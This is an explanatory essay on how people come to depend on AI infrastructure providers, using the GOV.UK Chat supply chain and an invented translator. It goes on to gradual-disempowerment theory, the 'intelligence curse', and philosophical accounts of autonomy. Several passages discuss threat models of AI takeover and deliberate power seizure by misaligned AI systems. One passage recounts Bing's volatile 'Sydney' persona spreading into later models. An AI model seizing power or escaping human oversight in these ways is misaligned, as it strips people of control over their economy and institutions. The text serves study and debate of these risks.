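# Dependence on AI infrastructure providers: autonomy, domination and gradual disempowerment

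## What AI providers supply and what it means to depend on them

AI infrastructure providers are the companies that supply the chips, cloud computing or general-purpose models that others need to use artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the people who encounter these models never buy anything from the providers. They encounter a model as a feature in a word processor, a chat window in a government app or a program that sorts job applications. The organisation offering the service often rents the model from a second company, which rents its computers from a third. As work, income and public services come to depend on such arrangements, what people lose by needing them becomes a practical question, as does whether it matters that nobody set out to create the need.

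### The layers of supply

The economists Gambacorta and Shreeti divide the AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses nearly the same division in its June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*.

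AI hardware itself comes from a chain of suppliers. As the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) explains, Nvidia designs most of the graphics processors that train and run AI models but owns no factories. It pays foundries to make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. The foundries need machines that print tiny circuit patterns, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines needed for the newest chips. Data centre operators then install the chips in servers and add power, cooling and networks, and cloud providers sell access to the computing power. Foundation models, here called general-purpose models, run on that computing power. A developer trains such a model once, on very large amounts of data, and other companies then put it to many uses. Applications are the products people open. One company may operate in several layers. Amazon, for example, designs chips,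 runs the largest cloud business and offers models of its own.

A British government chatbot shows how the layers fit together. *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued in October 2025, lists the chatbot's parts. A user types a question into the GOV.UK app on an Apple or Android phone. The government's own software, which runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), checks the question for card numbers and other personal data and stores the question in an Amazon database. An Amazon model called Titan turns the text into numbers so that the system can search some 700,000 fragments of official guidance for passages close in meaning. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from the company Anthropic, writes an answer from those passages, and a language model then checks the answer's tone and quality. The government reaches Claude through Amazon's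 Bedrock service and analyses the results with a Google product. Chips form the bottom layer, and Anthropic said in a post on its computing partnerships that it trains and runs Claude on processors from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

The record describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. The government has since offered the chatbot to people who sign in to the app, which had 563,000 registered users when Civil Service World published *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a post on the government's blog, still describes an AWS application that relies on Anthropic. The help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), names Anthropic but none of the companies further down the supply chain. Someone who asks the chatbot about a tax refund therefore depends on at least four or five firms but deals only with the government.

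That distance matters when a lower layer fails. On 20 October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted at least hundreds of companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025), which added that customers can often do little when a major supplier goes down. A commentator in IT Brief New Zealand listed the UK tax authority and Lloyds Bank among the services that went offline. The failure was in ordinary cloud computing, not AI, but AI applications depend on the same infrastructure. A Lloyds customer who could not reach her account that day had no contract with Amazon and could not take her business elsewhere.

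### Use, reliance and dependence

Relying on a service goes beyond using it, because it means making plans that assume the service will be available and will work. A person or organisation depends on a provider when it needs something the provider controls and would lose a lot of money, time or ability by replacing that thing or doing without it. What it would lose by leaving is called the exit cost.

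People can rely on a service without depending on it. A user of GOV.UK Chat may come to trust it after a few good answers, but DSIT lists the site's ordinary search and navigation as alternatives, and users could go back to those when the four-week test ended. People can also depend on a service they have never knowingly used, as the bank's customers depended on Amazon's. So a survey of how often people use AI, or how much they trust it, is a poor guide to how badly they would fare without it.

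Dependence also varies by layer. The Government Digital Service, which runs the chatbot, first built it on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude, Civil Service World reports, so it could evidently replace its model at that stage. Leaving Amazon would probably be harder, since the hosting, database and search index are all there, though Anthropic also sells Claude through Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A provider can also affect the layers above it without withdrawing anything. The chatbot's team does not train Claude and, according to its record, constantly watches for model updates that might change how the chatbot performs.

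In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, the computer scientist Herrera (2026) draws on older studies of infrastructure to set three conditions for calling a technology infrastructure. People organise their practices around it, their ability to take part depends on access to it, and they cannot replace it without serious disruption. The second condition adds to the idea of exit cost, because someone who gives up the system everyone else uses to apply for jobs may lose the chance to apply, not just a convenience. Herrera does not test these concepts on data, so how much of today's AI meets the conditions remains open.

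### Three things people may depend on providers for

People depend on AI providers most visibly for the tools of their work. A programmer, designer or translator who uses a model every day would be slower without it, at least for a time, and may be somewhat out of practice at doing the job unaided.

A worker's income can depend on a provider even when their skill does not. If clients set their prices and deadlines on the assumption that everyone uses a model, a worker who can manage without one still cannot earn the old rate. Small firms whose product is a thin layer over another company's model also depend on the provider, which can raise its price, change its terms or release a rival product. This warning comes from a BetaKit article paid for by Zoho, a software company that sells its own models, but the three possibilities are clear without the article. A model can also compete with the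 people who use it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by Computer Weekly, finds early evidence that junior jobs in writing and translation are among those most at risk.

When people depend on a model for access to services such as credit, benefits or health care, a bank or a ministry has usually chosen it for them. Most of the public systems known so far give advice and leave decisions to officials. DSIT says that its chatbot neither makes decisions nor assists with them, but users' questions can be pressing. Cummings (2026), in *GOV.UK app*, quotes a user who asked "is there financial help for someone who is unable to work?"

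Governments plan to go further. Anthropic has announced a pilot with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) of an assistant that would guide job seekers through government processes and remember them between visits, though they could opt out. FOX LA's *California launches ‘Ask CA’ AI tool to help residents access government services* reports that California is developing "Ask CA" with Claude to help residents find jobs and apply for disaster relief. The US government's chatbot, America.gov, runs at least partly on Google's Gemini, and Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reports plans to let people use it to enrol in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

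The other routes that stay open determine how much dependence any of this creates. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is adding an AI work assistant to a careers service that also has a telephone line and about 500 human advisers, according to its *Free careers support now available through Jobcentres*. In the United States, by contrast, an executive order directs officials to make America.gov the "single point of entry" to the services it covers online.

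An invented case combines the three. A freelance translator earns 3,000 a month and does 80% of her work through one provider's model. She first used it to draft routine documents, then took on more jobs with the hours it saved. If all her jobs pay alike, 2,400 of her income now comes from work done with the model. She would lose less than that if the model vanished, because she can still translate by hand, but the loss would be substantial. When work runs short, she looks for jobs through a recruitment platform and applies for benefits through a government assistant, both of which run on the same model as her translation software. She chose only the software. The recruiter and the benefits office each chose the model to save time or money, without knowing about each other or about her. Nobody planned for her tools, her pay and the help she would turn to if she lost them to depend on a single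 company.

### Autonomy, interference, domination and gradual disempowerment

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and decisions. Some philosophers think this requires only that a person would stand by her motives on reflection, while others think she must also have enough worthwhile options.

Interference is an act that removes, worsens or misrepresents someone's options. The provider interferes with the translator if it closes her account or lies to her about what its model can do. She may lose just as much if lightning strikes the data centre, but in that case nobody has interfered with her.

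A person is dominated when another party has the power to interfere with her at will, even if they never use it. A provider that has always treated the translator well may still dominate her if it could cut her off for any reason or none. This is called structural domination when the power rests on institutions and social positions, and not only on one agent's hold over another.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them step by step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these systems have served people tolerably well because they needed people's labour and thinking, and that AI may remove that need.

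### Unplanned dependence and the seizure of power

In a deliberate seizure of power, a faction, a company's leadership or a misaligned AI system (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) forms a plan, perhaps hides it, and acts to gain an advantage that others cannot reverse. Much of the research on catastrophic risk from AI has dealt with sudden moves of this kind by AI systems, or with deliberate misuse by people. Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that competition could gradually disempower people, even without a sudden jump in what AI can do or a coordinated grab for power. Firms hand work and then decisions to AI because it is cheaper or faster, and those that hold back lose ground to those that do not. The translator is under the same pressure on a small scale, because if she refuses to use the model, her rivals will deliver sooner and charge less.

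Each decision that led to her situation would look reasonable to an auditor, so there is no plot that someone could foil by exposing it.

The translator's dependence was unplanned only in the sense that nobody planned the combined effect of the choices that led to it. Providers do plan to win and keep customers, and the OECD warns that firms active in several layers can bundle AI with their existing products and make switching more expensive. Even a provider that never sought power over her has it, and its next owners may find ways to use it.

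Her dependence also falls short of gradual disempowerment. People run the company she depends on, so the influence she loses may simply pass to them. Kulveit and colleagues take that danger seriously, but they also describe a further one, in which the managers too hand over their decisions to systems that work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. Dependence on providers might be a step towards that, or it might equally go no further than a familiar kind of corporate power.

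### Four questions to keep apart

Whether the translator has lost anything that matters is really four questions, and different kinds of evidence bear on them.

| Question | In the translator's case | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Does dependence exist? | Could she replace the model, and at what cost? | Market data on providers and exit costs; reports of what happened when people lost access |
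| Does it reduce autonomy? | Are her decisions, and the abilities behind them, still her own? | Philosophical argument about what autonomy requires; experiments and usage records on skill and judgement |
| Is it domination? | Could the provider worsen her options at will? | Philosophical argument about power; contracts, laws and past cases; the experience of groups who already live on what others control |
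| Does intent change the answer? | Would a plan behind her situation make it worse? | Philosophical argument about harm and responsibility; theory of how influence can erode without a plan |

The answers can differ. Nearly everyone depends on an electricity company, but few would say that it runs their lives. Similarly, a provider might be indispensable to the translator without dominating her, if the law forbade it to cut her off without good cause and a court would enforce the rule. Market figures can establish that she has few alternatives, but not that this wrongs her. Philosophical argument can establish that a certain kind of power would dominate her, but whether any actual company holds that power is a separate question. Intent, blame and harm also need separate treatment. If nobody planned her situation, there may be nobody to blame for it, but her income could still fall by just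 as much.

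## Theory: how human influence could erode without anyone planning it

The translator came to depend on one company because she, her clients, a recruiter and a benefits office each made a sensible choice. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a whole society could lose control of its future in much the same way. Their January 2025 paper presents a theory with historical examples but no new data. They use "alignment" for institutions as well as AI systems, so an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They do not claim that present institutions are just.

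### The argument in six steps

1. People take part in large systems, such as the economy and the state, which mostly deliver what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep the systems in line. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people's labour and thinking.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thinking, people lose some of both kinds of hold over them, and the results may drift away from what people want.
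4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

People exercise explicit control when they vote, strike, boycott a company or buy from its rival. Implicit alignment works without anyone intending it. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US output and pay for labour at about 60%, so most of the economy depends on people as both buyers and workers. Governments similarly need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator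 needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Explicit control depends on implicit alignment more than the list suggests. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the company needs the customers' money. Votes may depend on it too, even though a citizen without a job has one vote like everybody else. Kulveit and his co-authors, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, think that states became more responsive to their citizens largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Rights won this way might outlast the state's need for its citizens, and much of the disagreement over the theory is about whether they would.

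The theory also depends on AI being different from earlier machines. Looms and calculators took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, often at better pay. Kulveit and his co-authors assume that AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for human thinking across nearly all the remaining tasks. If AI stops well short of that, production will still need people and most of the argument fails.

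### Why organisations would hand over the work

Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures that would push firms to replace people. The most familiar is competition, because firms that hold back lose out to rivals. Governments face similar pressure, since those that insist on human planners and officers may fear falling behind those that do not.

AI is also far easier to scale up than a workforce. Each new translator takes years to train, but a company with a working model can run another copy at any hour and in any country for the price of the computing. This gives investors a reason to prefer businesses that grow by adding computers.

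Gaps in regulation add to AI's advantage over human workers. Employers generally owe their staff a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, and owe nothing comparable for software. Kulveit and his co-authors wrote that AI operated in a regulatory vacuum, which was an overstatement even in early 2025. The philosopher Petr Jedlička, a critic of the theory, points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that China had issued binding rules by 2023 and the European Union by 2024. But insofar as such rules govern what AI systems may do, they do not change the difference in cost between staff and software.

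The remaining pressure is falling investment in human skill, which can start before AI can do the work. A student who expects models to translate well in five years has less reason to spend four years learning to translate. If enough students share that expectation, universities close their courses, fewer translators qualify, and clients turn to models partly because they cannot find a human translator.

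These pressures explain why organisations would adopt AI, but not why people would lose influence, since a tool can also strengthen its user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests one way adoption could lead to that loss. People may first lose work to other people who use AI. If those users rely on an assistant's values instead of their own, important work could drift away from human values before any fully automated firm exists.

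### How losses in one system spread to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the ways institutions check one another can also spread harm. Governments regulate firms, voters dismiss governments, and public opinion restrains both, but firms can also influence governments and the public. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. A firm that profits from automation has similar means, and a reason to use them against rules that would slow it down. If it succeeds, it earns more and can lobby harder.

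Changes in the state's finances could also weaken citizens' influence over it. As wages shrink and AI profits grow, the treasury would draw more of its revenue from companies and less from workers, and the government would lose one of its reasons to keep the population educated, healthy and content. AI may also help the police watch people more closely and break up protests sooner, which would make it harder for citizens to put pressure on the state.

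Culture matters here because it affects what people want. Kulveit and his co-authors treat ideas and customs as things that spread from person to person, some because they help those who adopt them and some because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, even harmful ideas needed living people to spread them, which limited the damage because a community that ruined itself stopped passing on its ideas. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep an idea in circulation without that limit. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the data for later models, and other companies' models could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the personality could persist without benefiting anyone.

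*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and treats culture as the start of the whole spiral, because culture is where people form the values they bring to politics and markets. It presents the effects of social media on elections and public trust as proof that this has already happened, but cites only one book chapter from 2014, which is weak support for so large a claim. The argument made by Kulveit and his co-authors doesn't depend on culture coming first, since on their account the losses can start anywhere.

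*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that remedies can shift the burden from one part of society to another. Suppose that AI takes people's wages and the government replaces them with payments funded by taxes on AI firms. People keep their incomes, but they now rely on the state just as the state has stopped relying on them. The attempt to repair the economy puts more weight on politics, which is under strain for its own reasons. Asking the government to protect culture from AI has the same problem, because it gives officials more power over what people read and hear.

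### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence even as they grow richer. In a hypothetical economy, output is 100 and workers earn 60 of it in wages. AI then doubles output to 200, but the wage share falls to 20%, so wages drop to 40. The government taxes the owners of the machines and pays workers another 40. Workers' total income rises to 80, but half of it now comes from the government.

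| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Transfers to workers | 0 | 40 |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 80 |
| Workers' share of output | 60% | 40% |
| Part of workers' income that comes from transfers | none | half |

The workers are a third better off, and the usual statistics would show an economic boom. But their share of what the economy produces has dropped from 60% to 40%, and half their income now depends on whoever decides the transfers. They could defend their old wages by threatening to strike, but a strike does little to protect transfers, which are not paid in return for work. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment: people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of influence declines.

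Income is only a rough measure of influence, and it also matters who decides the transfers. If the workers elect the parliament that sets the payments, and the parliament can still make the companies pay, they have kept much of their power in another form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence need not lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence.

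In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy around them is rich. Suppose that necessities cost the workers in the example 30 before the change, and that demand from data centres then raises land and energy prices until the same goods cost 50. With the transfers, the workers have 80 and can afford them. A single government decision to cancel the transfers would leave them with 40, which is not enough. Kulveit and his co-authors also imagine a harsher case in which no payment is enough, because AI firms can outbid people for land and power, and suppliers stop making goods for customers who account for so little of the market. Entertainment might remain cheap and plentiful even if housing did not.

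### Where the providers come in

Kulveit and his co-authors emphasize influence passing to the AI systems themselves. Drago and Laine (2025), in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, are more concerned with the companies and governments that own the systems. They compare these owners to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or minerals rather than from taxing their citizens. Such a state gains little revenue by educating its people, and many resource-rich countries have stayed poor and badly governed, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect firms and governments that earn their money from AI to lose interest in people for the same reason.

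AI providers would take the place of the oil company in this picture. They would sell models to firms and governments that use them to replace staff, and so collect part of what every industry used to pay in wages. When a client replaces a translator with a model subscription, some of the translator's fee goes to the provider. Drago and Laine also propose a way to recognise the change from public accounts. The curse would be taking hold if ordinary countries came to depend on revenue from AI companies much as oil states depend on oil. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%.

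The comparison gives the theory mixed support from history. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar resource income per person and long periods under a single ruler. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway put its oil money into a fund worth over $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine discuss all three countries and cite a study that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Rulers who could neglect their people therefore do not always do so, and institutions that predated the money seem to explain much of the difference. Drago and Laine reply that few countries are governed as well as Norway, and that AI would be a stronger curse than oil because it does not run out and could replace the officials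 and soldiers whom even an oil state needs.

AI also differs from oil in that its providers may not earn rents, meaning income from controlling something scarce. An oil state earns them because nobody else can pump from its wells, but an AI company with many capable rivals could not charge much more for a model than the model costs to run. Some parts of the argument therefore require a few dominant providers, while others would hold even in a competitive market.

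| Link in the argument | With many competing providers | With only a few |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace workers with AI | Yes, perhaps faster, because competition lowers the price | Yes, though high prices may slow it |
| Wages fall as a share of income | Yes; customers gain, as do owners of whatever stays scarce, such as land | Yes; providers keep more of the gain |
| The state relies less on taxing wages | Yes | Yes, and a few large taxpayers can bargain with it |
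| Decisions pass to systems that people cannot follow | Yes | Yes |
| Providers live on rents | Hardly, since rivals would undercut them | Yes |
| One provider can impose its terms on users | Only where switching is expensive | Yes |

Splitting the largest provider into ten companies might protect the translator from a sudden price rise, but it would not bring back clients who no longer need a translator.

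The number of providers is also separate from who owns them. If every citizen held an equal stake in the AI companies, whether there were ten or one, the profits would reach everybody and the workers in the example would not need transfers. Broad ownership would address a large part of Drago and Laine's worry. It would do less about the loss of control to AI systems, because shareholders who cannot follow what the managers' software does cannot direct it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that the series absorbed in modified form, likewise treats humanity's collective position as the main concern, rather than inequality between people.

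### Damage that accumulates until something breaks

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another catastrophe that could happen without anyone planning it as a whole. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. She contrasts this with a sudden AI takeover, which she calls decisive. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, disinformation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have already weakened most countries when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments fail to cooperate.

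Dependence is dangerous for a different reason in this account. Kulveit and his co-authors worry about a world that runs smoothly without regard for people, whereas Kasirzadeh worries about one whose parts rely on each other so closely that a failure spreads. The final attack in her scenario is deliberate, but nobody intends the fragility that makes it fatal. The scenario's figures, such as the loss of nearly 40% of jobs, are assumptions. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to model these feedback effects and test the models against historical data.

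### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks both accounts treat society as passive, describing only feedback that worsens the decline and leaving out feedback that would slow it, above all organised conflict. People often respond to what they believe a technology will do to them before it happens. New machines have provoked revolts before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, demanding rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were.

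He also doubts that decline would be uniform. The European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States, and China's government controls its companies more tightly, so AI is likely to spread at different speeds and with different effects. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological one. Fear of very powerful AI might lead governments to halt its development before it arrives.

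Jedlička's charge that the theory omits corrective feedback is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation and how institutions constrain one another at some length, and propose taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight. They argue that AI weakens these checks while the pressure grows. They also account for expectations, since falling investment in skill works entirely through them. The criticism is fairer in a narrower form: they give reasons why each check might fail, but never work out how a long political fight would change the course of events while the checks still worked.

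The main disagreement is probably about timing. The screenwriters could hurt the studios because the studios still needed their scripts. If people resist while employers and governments need them, they may win rules that last. If they wait until AI can do most of the work, a strike does the employer little harm, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect surveillance to make revolt harder as well. Drago and Laine similarly argue that rulers who buy off a restless population can always return to repression once the danger has passed. Jedlička's own history is less encouraging on this point, since he grants that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect.

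People may also wait because there is no clear moment to act. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative scenario set around 2049, describes governments that rush to rescue visibly collapsing industries but leave slower losses uncorrected. The scenario offers one explanation for inaction, though it cannot show that governments would behave this way. Dependence could also lead to inaction. Jedlička predicts that people who live off the AI industry will form a political bloc to defend it, opposed by the people it has displaced. The translator, who earns 80% of her income with a model, might resent the provider and still vote against a law that would shut the model down.

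Kulveit and his co-authors respond to the argument about uneven adoption by saying that countries which hold back may lose economic weight to those that do not, so the strongest economies could be the ones where people have the least say. It is uncertain how strong this pressure is, since many European countries have kept expensive welfare states for decades while competing with countries that spend far less on theirs.

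Jedlička still does not rule out the theory. He accepts that events could follow it for a long time before unrest erupts with little warning, and that a failed revolt might entrench the order it attacked.

### Would human work keep its value?

Economists have reasons to expect paid work to continue even if AI can do everything. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) models a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. In his model, computing power keeps growing but remains scarce, so a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. Suppose matching a day of a translator's work takes 50 units of computing power, and each unit could produce goods worth $2 elsewhere. Her day is then worth $100 to an employer, however good the machines are.

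Restrepo divides work into bottleneck tasks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary tasks, which need not. Energy supply is likely a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality are probably supplementary. In the long run, AI takes part in all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

Restrepo disputes the popular argument from comparative advantage that people would specialise in whatever they are least bad at and leave the rest to AI. The supply of human labour stays roughly fixed while computing grows, so an essential task that only people performed would limit growth in everything else. It would then be profitable to use computers for that task too. People could still do it alongside the machines, but their pay could not exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them.

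He finds that wages stay positive and are on average higher than before AGI, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero. As a simplified example, suppose that all human work is worth 100 units of computing and that each unit, human or machine, earns the same. If machine computing grows from 100 units to 900 and then to 9,900, workers' share of income falls from half to a tenth and then to a hundredth, even though nobody's pay falls.

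The model therefore counts against absolute disempowerment while supporting the relative kind. A government in Restrepo's economy would have well-paid citizens and would still draw almost none of its revenue from taxing their wages. His reassurance about absolute levels also rests on particular assumptions. Workers receive what they add to output, as they would in a competitive market, and the only inputs are labour and computing, with energy counted as part of the latter. Land cannot run short in such a model, and scarce land is one of the things that Kulveit and colleagues fear people would be unable to afford. The results also describe where the economy ends up, and wages could fall for years on the way there. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, a provider.)

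A more familiar hope is that people will always prefer a human teacher or therapist. Restrepo is sceptical, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Drago and Laine accept that parents will want human teachers but doubt that anyone will have a reason to fund the schools. Their reply seems to assume that parents have already lost both their money and their votes, since parents with either could fund schools because they want them, whatever the return to the treasury. Still, the demand for human work could come to depend heavily on transfers, and a population that lives on them can pay its teachers only as long as the payments continue.

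### How far a causal story can go

None of these authors has fitted a model of declining human influence to data. Kulveit and colleagues include a graph in which wages rise and then collapse as machines take over the last tasks, but it is a simplified illustration that follows earlier simulations. Restrepo derives exact results from his assumptions but does not establish whether those assumptions will hold.

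A causal account without measurements can establish that an outcome is possible. If each step is plausible and none requires a conspirator, the absence of a conspiracy does not prove safety. But such an account cannot establish how likely the outcome is or how quickly it would happen. Suppose that replacement by AI reduces people's influence by 3% a year, and that elections, courts and unions restore 1%. The net loss would halve people's influence in about 35 years. If the same institutions restored 3%, there would be no decline. Both futures are consistent with the causes that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, and their disagreement with Jedlička is largely about which is closer to the truth.

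The theory also helps in deciding what to measure. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how much voting still affects what governments do. They would also measure AI's share of national income separately from the shares going to labour and other capital. The theory would be less plausible if AI took over much of the work in a country but wages kept their share of income, or the government kept responding to voters whose taxes no longer funded it.

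## Argument: does dependence reduce personal autonomy?

Plato and Aristotle both thought that the best human life was self-sufficient, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The translator moved further from that ideal when she began to rely on a model, but she had never met it, since she already needed clients, editors and dictionaries. Feminist philosophers objected that the ideal was based on the self-made man and ignored the parents, teachers and friends who make people capable of deciding anything. Baumann observes in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (2008) that the debate has largely moved from whether autonomy has social conditions to what those conditions are. So dependence reduces autonomy only if it damages something that autonomy requires.

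The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into competency and authenticity. Competency is the ability to reason, control oneself and avoid systematic self-deception, while authenticity means acting on desires and values that are in some sense one's own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire a person's own, and about whether her circumstances matter as well as her state of mind.

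### Endorsing one's own motives

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to crave it. When he takes the drug anyway, he is moved by "a force other than his own" (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). A willing addict is glad of the same craving and would do whatever it took to get it back if it faded (*Frankfurt's Theory*, Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi). Frankfurt was writing about free will, and he thought that even the willing addict lacks it in one sense, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But the willing addict has made his motive his own, and theorists of autonomy adopted that idea.

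The translator could resemble either man. Suppose she opens the model each morning before reading the text she has to translate. If she wishes she would read first but can't break the habit, the habit overrides her preference. If she likes the arrangement because it frees her afternoons, she endorses it. More likely, her case falls between the two. She dislikes working this way, but her clients' deadlines leave no time for anything else. Her desires are still consistent, because on reflection she would rather use the model than lose the work. She therefore passes Frankfurt's test, although she would choose differently in a different market.

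Gerald Dworkin added a condition about how a person comes to endorse her desires. She must identify with them after critical reflection, and no influence may have made that process "in some way alien to the individual", as Vice (1999) quotes him in *Personal Autonomy*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists manipulation, coercion, psychological disturbance and unacceptable social conditioning among the influences this rules out, and notes that the theory still has to spell them out. The translator meets Dworkin's conditions if the provider was honest about how often its model makes mistakes, but not if her approval rests on a lie about it. Vice argues that someone can meet both conditions and still lack autonomy.

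John Christman looks at how a desire developed, because of a problem for all theories that appeal to higher-order desires. If a desire needs a higher-order desire to certify it, because someone might have planted it, then someone might have planted the higher-order one too, and so on. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats Frankfurt's approach and the more historical one of Dworkin and Christman as different answers to this regress. Christman's test is roughly whether the person would have resisted the process that gave her the desire if she had paid attention to it. The translator came to like the model over many months. If she liked it more because its drafts were good, she would have had no reason to resist. She might well have resisted if its makers had designed it to make unaided work feel tedious.

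These accounts are procedural, meaning that they put no limit on what a person may value, so long as she came to value it in the right way. That protects her from people who think they know her interests better than she does. The philosopher Uma Narayan goes further and counts a choice as autonomous whenever a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion. Her standard is useful for deciding whether the state may overrule the translator, but less useful for deciding whether the translator has lost anything, since almost every adult meets it.

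### Having enough worthwhile options

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend his life there with enough food. The man can decide little more than when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. Even if he thinks clearly and nobody manipulates him, he does not run his own life, because his choices are all trivial. Raz also describes a woman on an island who is hunted by a fierce animal and whose choices are momentous but all about staying alive.

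The translator has more options than Raz's man in the pit. She can no longer earn her old income translating by hand, but she has gained other options, such as working shorter hours or taking on subjects that used to take her too long. Raz's condition sets a threshold, so a person can lose some options and still meet it. If translating by hand was one decent way of working among several, she is still autonomous without it. The loss is more serious if it was the only work she thought worth doing and every other trade has gone the same way.

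Independence, which coercion and manipulation can undermine, is a separate matter. Clients who will pay only the lower rate do not coerce her, but a provider that threatened to delete her files unless she accepted new terms probably would. Manipulation can distort how she chooses among her options without removing any of them.

### Controlling one's circumstances

Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected feminist work on autonomy in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), whose title became the usual name for the approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes two kinds of relational theory. In causal theories, relationships and social conditions help a person become autonomous or prevent it, while in constitutive theories, some of those conditions are part of what autonomy is.

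Marina Oshana defends a constitutive theory, on which an autonomous person has "de facto power and authority" over the choices that matter to the direction of her life. A slave lacks this power even if he accepts his position after long reflection, and even if his owner gives him what he wants. The translator's case is much milder, but she can count as less autonomous on Oshana's account even though she does not on Frankfurt's or Raz's. Four-fifths of the translator's income comes from work done with a service whose price, terms and behaviour a company can change without asking her. She may be content with the service and have plenty of other things to do, and still have little control over that part of her life.

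Read strictly, the condition excludes too many people. An employee with one employer, or a freelancer with one large client, has no more control than the translator. Oshana's clearest examples involve severe constraint, and a theory that treated the translator and the slave alike would not be very useful. Mackenzie's later work avoids this problem by treating autonomy as having several dimensions that can vary separately. The translator could then govern herself well but have little self-determination, which covers the freedoms and opportunities her society gives her.

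Critics also object that Oshana's condition tacitly assumes a view about how people should live. On her account, someone who joins a strict religious order after years of thought stops being autonomous, even though she chose to live under another's authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that the concept then applies only to ways of life the theorist approves of. Defenders reply that a purely neutral concept cannot explain why people value autonomy so highly.

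Appeals to intuition do not settle this question, as Khader (2020) points out. Some theorists regard a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while others think racism has diminished that person's autonomy. They would also disagree about a translator who campaigned for a legal right to move her glossaries and past work to another provider. She is directing her life with unusual determination, but only because she lacks a kind of control that others have without campaigning for it.

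### Why the same person gets different verdicts

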